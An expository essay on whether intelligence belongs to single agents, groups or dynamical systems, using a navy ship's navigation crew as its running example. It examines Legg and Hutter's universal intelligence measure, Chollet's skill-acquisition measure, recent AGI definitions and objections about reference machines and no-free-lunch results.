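# Does intelligence belong to individual agents, to groups or to dynamical systems?

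## What the disagreement is about

Most psychologists and AI researchers who define intelligence treat it as an ability that a single person, animal or machine has. Others place it in a person together with tools and surroundings, in a group, in a dynamical system (roughly, anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule), or in the process by which separate individuals come to exist. The choice affects what psychologists and AI developers test and what they compare it with. The choice is difficult in cases like ship navigation, where many people and instruments together produce one answer.

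### A crew fixes its position

The crew of a large navy ship near land has to keep working out where the ship is. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the routine aboard an American helicopter transport ship that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied. At a signal over the intercom, two sailors on opposite sides of the ship sight three landmarks through alidades, which are telescopic sights with a compass scale. They call in each landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees, to the bridge, where a recorder logs the numbers and repeats them aloud. A plotter then uses a protractor-like tool called a hoey to draw a line on the chart for each bearing, and the ship lies where the lines cross. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the water's depth, and the navigator and an assistant supervise. Up to ten people take part, the cycle usually repeats every three minutes, and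 nobody is aware of everything that is going on at any one moment.

Two lines would be enough to locate the ship. The third is a check, because the three lines cross in a small triangle and a wrong bearing makes the triangle bigger. Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that navigation teams made mistakes at a surprisingly high rate and corrected nearly all of them within the team. The sailor at the alidade can do the job while thinking of a bearing as just three digits on a scale.

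When a ship is navigated well, it is hard to say what is doing the navigating. One candidate is the navigator, who understands the whole procedure, and for most of a voyage one person does all the navigation alone. Near port, though, the work can be more than any one person could do in the time, which is a reason to credit the crew. The charts and instruments are also candidates. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, the philosopher Giere contrasts the usual view, that such things aid thinking that happens in someone's head, with Hutchins's view that they are parts of the system that does the thinking. Giere's simpler example is long multiplication. Few people can multiply 456 by 789 in their heads. With pencil and paper, they write the figures down, follow the steps in order and recall only the products of single digits. On the account Giere adopts, the person and the written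 figures together do the multiplying.

### Agents and dynamical systems

Researchers who attribute intelligence to individuals mostly use the vocabulary of agents. An agent is a system that somebody describes as receiving observations and choosing actions, and its environment is everything outside it that responds to those actions. If the plotter is the agent, his observations are the numbers the recorder reads out and his actions are the lines he draws. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, measuring how well it is doing. An instructor in a simulator, for example, might award one point for every fix within fifty metres of the true position. The plotter's policy is the rule that leads from all his observations and rewards so far to his next action, whether or not he can state it. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) notes that this approach is practical because an evaluator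 can judge a system by its outward behaviour without examining what goes on inside.

The definition of an agent doesn't specify where the agent ends. If the agent is the plotter alone, the intercom, the chart and the sailors at the alidades are all part of his environment. If the agent is the whole crew, their calls to one another are internal communication, and the environment is the harbour, the tide and the other ships.

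A dynamical system has no such line built in. It is a set of possible states with a rule for how the state changes over time. A state is everything about the system at one moment that affects what it does next. For the ship, that might be its position, heading, speed and rudder angle. The description need not mention observations, actions or goals. A modeller can put the hull, the current, the helmsman's hands and the plotter's pencil into one state and follow how they change together, but still has to choose which quantities to include.

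### What a definition of intelligence is for

People define intelligence for different purposes. Some want to decide which things have it. Others want to rank things by it, explain why some succeed where others fail, or build something that will succeed. A definition that serves one purpose well can be useless for another, so *Intelligence as information processing* (2021) argues that several definitions of one phenomenon can give broader insight than a single narrow one.

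In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. This definition works for ranking people who take the same test, but it doesn't explain why one of them scores higher. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, discuss it as an example of circularity in the measurement of intelligence. Very broad definitions have the opposite problem. If intelligence means any cognitive strategies that let a creature adapt to its environment, then every surviving species has it, and the word, as *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) concedes, "loses discriminatory power". That is a problem for anyone who wants to sort or rank by intelligence, though it may not matter to a biologist who wants to explain how migratory birds find their way.

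The same problem affects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a common language for AGI for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the best standard for assessing risk may not be the best for measuring progress, because the first depends on a decision about which risks matter most. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied rival definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on a profile of mental abilities or on efficiency at learning new skills. Under a definition based on economic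 value, the claim could not be judged without figures on how much human labour the systems replace. One person chose the definitions and scored them, so the individual results are less reliable than the finding that they differ.

An officer deciding on promotions aboard the ship needs a measure of each person. An investigator who wants to know why the ship ran aground needs to know how the crew passed bearings from the alidades to the chart, which individual test scores do not show. The disagreement over whether to credit the navigator or the crew comes partly from such differences in purpose, but some of it would remain even if everyone had the same purpose.

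### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments against the individual view often run together claims that need different evidence.

The causal claim is that other people, tools or surroundings helped to produce an individual's intelligence. This is plainly true aboard ship. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice who had to say, at noon, how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at 1600, when it was already west of the entrance. He marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour, without allowing for the time needed to reach that point, and a more experienced quartermaster pointed out the mistake. A novice who learns from a correction like this improves because of his crew.

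The bearer claim is that the larger system, not the individual, is the bearer of intelligence, meaning the thing that has it. On this view, the crew and its instruments together navigate well, and praising the navigator's intelligence credits a part with an ability of the whole. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, comes close to this claim when he writes that human cognition is "not just influenced by culture and society" but is itself a cultural and social process. However, he is writing about cognition, and showing that a crew is a cognitive system doesn't show that it is intelligent, because such a system could still navigate badly.

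There are also intermediate positions. Blomberg points out in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* that a researcher may study a sailor's surroundings closely, because the sailor exploits them, and still hold that all the sailor's thinking goes on inside him. Another may count the alidade as part of the sailor's thinking without granting that the crew itself remembers or perceives anything. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts tools as parts of a cognitive system but holds that every such system is centred on a living organism. Kiverstein and Newsome (2012) report in *Socially distributed cognitive agency* that Hutchins disagrees with him.

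The relativity claim is that an amount of intelligence has meaning only relative to a stated setting, task set or description. On this claim, the question of how good the plotter is has no answer until somebody specifies the waters, the chart, the instruments and the time between fixes.

None of these claims entails another. Suppose the novice becomes an expert and takes a watch alone. His crew helped produce his skill, so the causal claim is true of him. But the skill may now belong entirely to him, and a single number might measure it in every sea. So the causal claim doesn't entail the bearer claim or the relativity claim.

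We can test the reverse direction with an impossible case, in which sailors come into existence by accident, each already able to do one step of the routine. No teacher or tool helped produce their abilities, so the causal claim is false of every one of them. At their stations they could still work out the ship's position together, although none could do it alone, and a defender of the bearer claim would say the same of them as of an ordinary crew. An examiner might also still be unable to say how good any of them was without naming a harbour.

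The bearer claim and the relativity claim are also independent of each other. A stone weighs less on the Moon than on the Earth, but the weight belongs to the stone in both places. Likewise, a navigator might have different levels of ability in familiar and strange harbours, both of them his. Somebody could also hold that crews are the bearers of intelligence and still rank all crews on one scale covering every kind of task. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) describe the standard view as a set of assumptions that intelligence is individual, general and measurable on a single scale, all of which they reject. An argument of that kind needs a further premise to get from what has intelligence to whether anyone can compare amounts of it.

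### How common the individual view is

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. They concluded from the recurring features that intelligence belongs to "an individual agent" interacting with one or more environments. By their own definition, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also expressed this as a formula for an agent's expected reward across all computable environments.

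The entries largely support them. The American Psychological Association's definition begins with how individuals differ from one another, and the psychologist Walter Bingham defines intelligence as the ability of an organism to solve new problems. No entry explicitly attributes intelligence to a group, although several from AI use only the term "a system", which would include a crew. A few entries refer to culture. Anne Anastasi ties intelligence to the abilities a person needs for survival and advancement within a particular culture, and Howard Gardner ties it to problems and products that people value in one or more cultural settings. These definitions lean towards the relativity claim but still attribute intelligence to the person. Ricardo Gudwin goes further and holds that we cannot consider how an intelligent system functions separately from its environment and concrete situation.

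Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions is evidence of how people use the word "intelligence". They did not draw a random sample, and they had already built their own formal definition. They also grant that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

Practice in AI mostly follows the same pattern. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, benchmarks mostly attribute what they measure to individual models, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses one well-educated adult as its standard. There are exceptions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, informally characterises superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans and lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) states that human intelligence is "already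 a collective property, not an individual one".

### The positions and where they part

Five positions have a developed literature:

- Intelligence belongs to a single agent, and its measure is the agent's success over many environments.
- Intelligence belongs to an agent together with the parts of its setting on which its performance depends, a system that Barack and Jaegle call an agent-in-context.
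- Intelligence belongs to groups and cultures, which have abilities that nobody could predict from a knowledge of their members taken singly.
- Intelligence is a way in which a dynamical system behaves, for example by reaching the same end state from many different starting states.
- Intelligence is individuation, the process by which a distinct individual with a boundary and a perspective comes to exist; the name for this view is open-ended intelligence.

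People who hold these views disagree on three questions. The first is who draws the system's boundary. Someone has to decide whether the system that navigates a ship includes the captain, the lighthouse or the office that printed the chart, and what counts as the system's goal. The answer might depend on how the parts interact, or only on what the observer wants to know.

They also disagree about whether groups have an ability of their own. A crew that fixes its position well might not be good at fighting a fire or planning a supply run. If the same crews did well at everything, and their members' talents did not account for it, groups would have something like the general factor that psychologists find in individuals, which is the statistical factor common to a person's scores on different mental tests. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) distinguishes a group's intelligence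 from social intelligence, which is an individual's ability to work with others, but predicts that groups will be more intelligent when their members have more social intelligence.

The remaining question is how much ability an individual carries from one setting to another. If the plotter still navigated well on a fishing boat off an unfamiliar coast, with no hoey and no recorder, that would support the individual view. Failure would be harder to interpret, because he might have lost a part of the system that his navigation depended on, or he might only need a week to learn the coast.

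## Legg and Hutter's definition and the case for measuring single agents

The best-known mathematical version of the individual view comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), they set out to turn their informal definition of intelligence into mathematics. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the full derivation of a measure they meant to cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, which differ so much in senses, speed and surroundings that no ordinary test would suit them all.

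### Actions, observations and rewards

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they need to formalise the agent, the environments and the goals. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and this repeats without end. Given the exchange so far, the agent's policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the environment, written μ, assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward.

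The definition includes a reward so that the agent can find out what its goal is. If a designer built a goal into the agent, an evaluator could test it only on that goal. An evaluator can explain a new goal to a person in words, but not to a dog or to most of the machines that Legg and Hutter had in mind. Animal trainers instead reward the right behaviour with food, and an evaluator can reward a machine with a number. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward depends on the environment, so a new environment gives the agent a new goal.

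Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. A player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. With heavily biased coins, a player who keeps track of the results will do better by switching to zero or two.

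### The value of a policy in one environment

Anyone measuring how well an agent does in an environment has to decide how much early success counts relative to later success. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second moves ahead after cycle 640.

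The usual solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for each cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward ten cycles away counts for about 60 per cent of its original value. An agent then has little reason to plan more than about twenty cycles ahead, and whatever factor the evaluator picks, some task will require planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no factor to choose, so they admit only environments whose total reward over all time never exceeds 1. An environment might offer up to 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The way each environment spreads its rewards over time determines how much early success counts, the total is always finite, and no environment can dominate the final score just by giving larger rewards.

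The value of policy π in environment μ, written V(π,μ), is the expected total reward, which is the average over all the ways the exchange could go, weighted by probability. It lies between 0 and 1.

One objection is that total reward in the real world has no fixed limit. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. A fuller model would have a separate goal system that interprets that state, rewards the agent and keeps the total within the limit. They include this system in the environment for simplicity.

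### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter took "a wide range of environments" to mean the widest range that makes sense. They couldn't use every probability rule, because most have no finite description. No computer could run a test in an environment with such a rule, and most of these environments would contain hardly any structure for an agent to learn. So they include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These environments can still involve chance, since a very short program can state the odds of coin tosses even though no program will predict a particular run. They also argue that this definition excludes little of practical interest, because no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

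There are infinitely many computable environments, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Similarly, an agent that has seen only part of its environment always has many hypotheses that fit what it has seen. If simple environments have more weight, agents that prefer simple hypotheses will do better on average.

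Legg and Hutter measure an environment's simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A long random string usually has a K close to its own length or higher, because no much shorter program produces it. Legg and Hutter describe each environment μ with a code, take K(μ) to be the complexity of that code, and give the environment a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit halves the weight. The choice of reference machine affects these weights and can change which of two agents scores higher.

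A complex environment can be easy. If it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing succeeds. The weight depends only on the length of the environment's shortest description.

Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum over all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

### An example with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A does very well in the simplest environment and badly in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in the simplest and good in the others.

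| Environment | Weight | A's value | A's contribution | B's value | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.525 | | 0.500 |

A comes out slightly more intelligent, although B does better in two of the three environments. After weighting, A's lead in the simplest environment is worth 0.25, while B's leads in the other two are worth 0.225 together. With equal weights, B would win with an average of about 0.67 to A's 0.43.

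Nobody can compute Υ exactly over the real, infinite set of environments, because no program can compute K for every input, but some agents can still be compared. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit even obvious regularities. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine can do nothing in the rest. A crude learner that tabulates which action tends to bring a reward after each observation beats both. It fails in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, but a learner that also remembers its last move succeeds there. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest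 expected future reward. No real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would fall on the scale, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score higher, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### The case for the measure

The measure depends only on outward behaviour, so it doesn't matter what the agent is made of. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in an enormous table, and many people feel that such a machine would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would be highly intelligent by their definition if it did well across a wide range of environments. They leave out efficiency for the same reason. They say that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

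The measure also puts very different agents on one scale. An IQ score is a person's position relative to a population. For machines, that population would change with every new product, and some members could be many orders of magnitude ahead of others. An agent's Υ doesn't depend on how other agents perform. An evaluator can't calculate Υ but could estimate it, for instance by generating environment programs at random and weighting the agent's results.

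Legg and Hutter's measure also separates ability from luck. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Players who answer yes get the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes. In this particular game, the man then shoots the player. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live, and so do better in that one environment. But a game with a fatal exception at the thirteenth note generally takes longer to describe than the same game without it, so it carries less weight, and the sensible player does better over many environments.

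Because the measure sums an agent's performance over many environments, it also separates general ability from skill at one task. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

These advantages don't depend on the agent being a single organism. In the formula an agent is just a policy, and Legg and Hutter say the definition applies to "any system that is able to receive and generate information" in pursuit of goals. A firm qualifies once somebody specifies its inputs, such as orders and market prices, and its outputs, such as shipments and price lists. For a swarm of robots, the input could be all their sensor readings together and the output all their movements. A navigation team takes in bearings and depths and produces a position. Anyone who believes groups are intelligent can therefore apply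 the measure to them, and researchers have run similar tests on artificial collectives.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the definition covers only individual creatures, but a weaker defence of the individual view. The plotter and the crew each have a score, and the formula gives no reason to call either of them the real navigator. We also can't tell from a high crew score whether it comes from the way the members work together or from one excellent navigator whom the others obey. Scoring a crew is also difficult in practice, because most of the environments in the sum have nothing to do with ships. Somebody would have to tell the crew how to turn its members' opinions into a single action, and part of the score would then reflect that procedure.

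### Chollet's measure of learning

A high Υ could come from learning quickly or from knowing a great deal at the outset. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, counted only learning quickly as intelligence. He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A program that stores millions of game positions, each with a good move, and copies the nearest match can play well while hardly generalising at all. Chess skill is a fair sign of intelligence in people because they must learn the game with abilities that are also useful for other things, but a machine can play well without those abilities.

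Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks. His formalism divides what Legg and Hutter call the agent into two parts. An "intelligent system" goes through training and produces a "skill program", and the skill program then faces new situations alone. If a training algorithm produces a neural network that plays one game, the algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is only its product. Leaving aside some averaging, each task adds to the system's intelligence the quantity

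value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Skill is the level the evaluator requires or, in another version of the formula, the highest level the system can reach. Priors measure how much of a solution the system contains before training, and experience measures how much new, relevant information it receives during training.

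Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. In Chollet's example, the training data are two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", which fails if the next point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

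Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.4 of experience and the second needs 1.0. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the first a factor of 0.6/0.6, or 1, and the second 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, so the faster learner gains twice as much from the task.

Block's table could have an enormous Υ, but by Chollet's measure it would have almost no intelligence, because it starts with the answers and has nothing left to generalise. Legg and Hutter's measure gives some credit for fast learning, since an agent that wastes early cycles loses early reward, but it doesn't subtract anything for built-in knowledge.

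Chollet also rejects a single scale for all agents. He argues that human minds are like human bodies, which can climb mountains and swim lakes but are unfit for most of the universe. People easily find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points, but do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. Any measurement therefore depends on the choice of tasks, and Chollet chooses those that matter to humans. This is a version of the relativity claim, but he still attributes intelligence to a single system. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) applies the idea to puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new grid, using only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, which people have without schooling.

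Chollet mentions groups mainly to point out a prejudice against calling them intelligent. He writes that markets, companies and science as an institution can be modelled as standalone systems that fit broadly accepted definitions of intelligence, but that people withhold the word because these systems aren't sufficiently human-like. He also grants that people who pool their efforts, or use external resources, can solve a somewhat wider range of problems than one person can. His formalism could apply to a company as readily as Legg and Hutter's could. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, suggests that the everyday notion of intelligence is too broad to reduce to efficient learning, though efficient learning is surely a manifestation of it.

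### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Most recent definitions still assess a single system but change what they measure about it. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, replaces the infinite set of environments with ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern IQ tests. The ten abilities include reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and each counts for 10 per cent of the total. A score of 100 per cent means the AI matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

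Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a model searches an external database to make up for unreliable recall, or keeps a huge amount of text in view to make up for its lack of lasting memory. They would accept an added module that continually adjusted the model's own weights in response to experience. They argue that looking up facts cannot replace a memory that learns, and that holding everything in view takes too much computation for work that lasts days or weeks. These are reasons to think current tools are poor substitutes, but a tool could still be part of what is intelligent, as pencil and paper are in Giere's account of long multiplication. The scheme also leaves other people out of what it measures, since it scores social intelligence only as an individual's ability to read faces and work out what others think.

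Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this kind of problem by treating general intelligence as adequate ability in every domain, and by varying how the domain scores combine. An ordinary average lets strength in mathematics make up for absent memory. If the scores were combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, GPT-5's total would be zero because it scored zero in one domain.

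*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without reference to the literature on human testing, which already defines it. In that literature, the general factor is a pattern of correlations across many test-takers, so the sum of one model's ten scores is not a general factor. Aguilera Briones rates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues highly for measurement and for naming its comparison group, but notes that it leaves unclear whether performance under prompting is enough. If a model succeeds only when a skilled person words the request, some of the success may be due to that person.

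In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) continues the search for a universal definition, seeking one that would allow fair comparison between humans and AI. Chen judges six candidates by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for replacing a vague concept with an exact one: similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

Chen objects to defining intelligence as the maximisation of reward, citing the experiments in which children could have more marshmallows if they waited. A tester who scores each moment separately will rate the greedy child as more intelligent, and one who looks only at the final count can't distinguish a child who planned to wait from one who waited by mistake. The first problem doesn't arise for Υ, which counts total reward. Legg and Hutter give a similar example, a playground slide on which an agent gets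 no reward for climbing, a large reward for sliding down and a small one for resting at the bottom. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding brings more than five times as much reward as resting, so a short-sighted agent scores lower. The second problem matters less when agents are tested in many environments, because a lucky mistake in one is unlikely to recur across the others. Chen's point about motivation is harder to answer. A person may play a puzzle for enjoyment while a machine plays only for the score, and the same reward then tests different things in each.

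Chen also objects that definitions based on success across environments, including Legg and Hutter's, are too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and some viruses infect several species, yet few people would call either intelligent. Chen adds that nobody can list all environments, so any actual test covers a biased selection.

Many people who define intelligence by adaptation still disagree with Legg and Hutter about whether the definition should require limited resources. Chen reports a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers in which 56 per cent agreed with Pei Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Legg and Hutter consider the condition of insufficient knowledge and resources either superfluous or wrong.

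Chen proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. For Chen, intelligence still belongs to a single agent, but that agent includes the modules through which an AI senses and acts, so that a lack of eyes or hands doesn't count against its intelligence.

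## Whether a score across all environments means anything

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a single intelligence score without specifying a task, place or purpose. Several critics deny that an agent has such an overall amount of intelligence. Some object to how the formula weights environments, or to averaging over all possible problems. Others object to its assumptions about goals and simplicity, or to its assumption that an agent thinks outside the world it acts in. Even if any of these objections succeeds, intelligence could still belong to individual agents, because an agent's intelligence could be relative to a task, place or purpose.

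### Changing the weights

In the example with three environments, agent A beat agent B by 0.525 to 0.500 with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. On another reference machine, the shortest descriptions of the same environments might take three bits, one bit and two bits, which would change the weights to 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. B would then win easily, even though neither agent behaves differently.

| Environment | New weight | A's contribution | B's contribution |
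|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly simplest | 1/8 | 0.1125 | 0.05 |
| Formerly middle | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Formerly most complex | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 0.2625 | 0.65 |

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity against this kind of problem is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers, an object's complexity differs by at most c bits, where c is the same for every object. This is because a program for one computer will run on the other with an interpreter in front of it, which adds only the interpreter's length. For a very long string, this constant hardly matters.

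Because complexity is an exponent in the weights, a difference of c bits can multiply or divide a weight by as much as 2^c. In the example, no complexity changes by more than two bits, but one environment's weight falls by three quarters and the other two weights double. With an interpreter 100 bits long, the factor could be about 10^30. The theorem does preserve very large leads, because no score can rise or fall by more than a factor of 2^c. An agent that scores more than 2^(2c) times as much as another on one machine therefore stays ahead on the other. When c is two, this guarantee requires a lead of more than sixteenfold, and A originally led by 5 per cent.

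The constant matters less in prediction. The standard predictor that favours short programs makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence a deterministic program could generate, and changing the machine adds only a limited number more, so the predictor eventually gets everything right on either machine. An agent that acts, however, may never recover from a mistake, or may never try the action that would reveal its mistake.

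Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI stick to any computable policy, such as doing nothing, as long as the policy promises more than a tiny reward. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has about half the weight. AIXI uses such weights to decide what to expect, so it expects any departure to end its rewards. It therefore keeps following the policy and never finds out whether the punishment is real.

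For example, suppose an agent earns one point for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the bad weights will keep getting a third of the bits right, while an agent that guesses at random gets half.

AIXI gets the highest possible score only when the evaluator uses the same reference machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a bad reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary measure. They can also lower AIXI's score by changing the measure instead. Suppose an environment gives zero reward forever after the first action AIXI would take, and full reward forever after any other first action. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, including doing nothing,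 there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

Nobody would choose these machines for a real test, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable set of probabilities over all universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another. No such set exists. Another suggestion is to accept only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Requiring short interpreters also doesn't rule out much. For example, if AIXI abandons the imposed policy only when its expected reward falls below about a thousandth of the maximum, the bad machine needs only about ten extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one.

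### Testing agents on a simple machine

A practical reply is that a simple machine will give sensible results even if strange ones don't. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tests this with a score called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Legg and Veness generated random programs in BF, a language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. The program reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Each extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so simple environments turn up more often without anyone having to compute Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took too long to respond. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

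Legg and Veness compared a random agent, an agent that mostly repeats whichever action has given the highest average reward, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order they expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did not rank first, apparently because it learns slowly. The results changed little when they varied the number of symbols the machine could store in each cell or swapped the order of the reward and the observation.

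This is good evidence that the measure can rank very different agents sensibly, and that small changes to a simple machine don't upset the ranking. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine, and they accept that others could cause serious problems. They point out that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour agents that are good with logical rules. Their experiment doesn't show how to compare these two kinds of agent.

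Legg and Veness also discuss a test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that used small artificial worlds with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. People did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on a prior idea of which environments test people fairly.

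An evaluator could instead restrict the environments to ones in which no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter note that if the agent can always get back to where it was, and looks further and further ahead over time, then an agent like AIXI eventually performs as well as possible whatever weights it started with. So a bad reference machine does no lasting harm in these environments. Ship navigation doesn't meet this condition, because a crew that has run aground can't go back and take the bearing again.

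The simplest reply is to state the weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a policy's intelligence as its value over a stated class of environments with stated weights. Such a score is no more arbitrary than a car's fuel consumption on a stated route, and two laboratories that use the same class and weights can compare their results. However, this reply accepts the relativity claim, because the agent has a separate score for each choice of class and weights, and there is no single amount of intelligence that all the scores measure.

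### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a result about search methods that became known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a searcher wants the best item in a finite set and can learn an item's quality only by testing it. If every possible assignment of qualities to items counts equally, then any two methods that never test the same item twice do equally well on average after the same number of tests. So if one method does better than another on some problems, it must do worse on others, and the differences cancel out on average.

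For example, if each of three closed boxes holds either a coin or nothing, there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens boxes 1 and 2, while another opens box 1, then opens box 3 if box 1 held a coin and box 2 if it didn't. When all eight arrangements have equal weight, the contents of box 1 give no information about the other boxes, so each searcher finds one coin on average, as would anyone else who opened two boxes.

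Suppose that boxes 1 and 3 match 80 per cent of the time. The first searcher still finds one coin on average. The second searcher's average rises to 1.15, because half the time there is a coin in box 1, and then box 3 has an 80 per cent chance of holding another. If boxes 1 and 3 match only 20 per cent of the time, the second searcher's average falls to 0.85. The theorem needs equal weights because, with them, a searcher can't use what it found in the boxes it opened to predict what is in the others.

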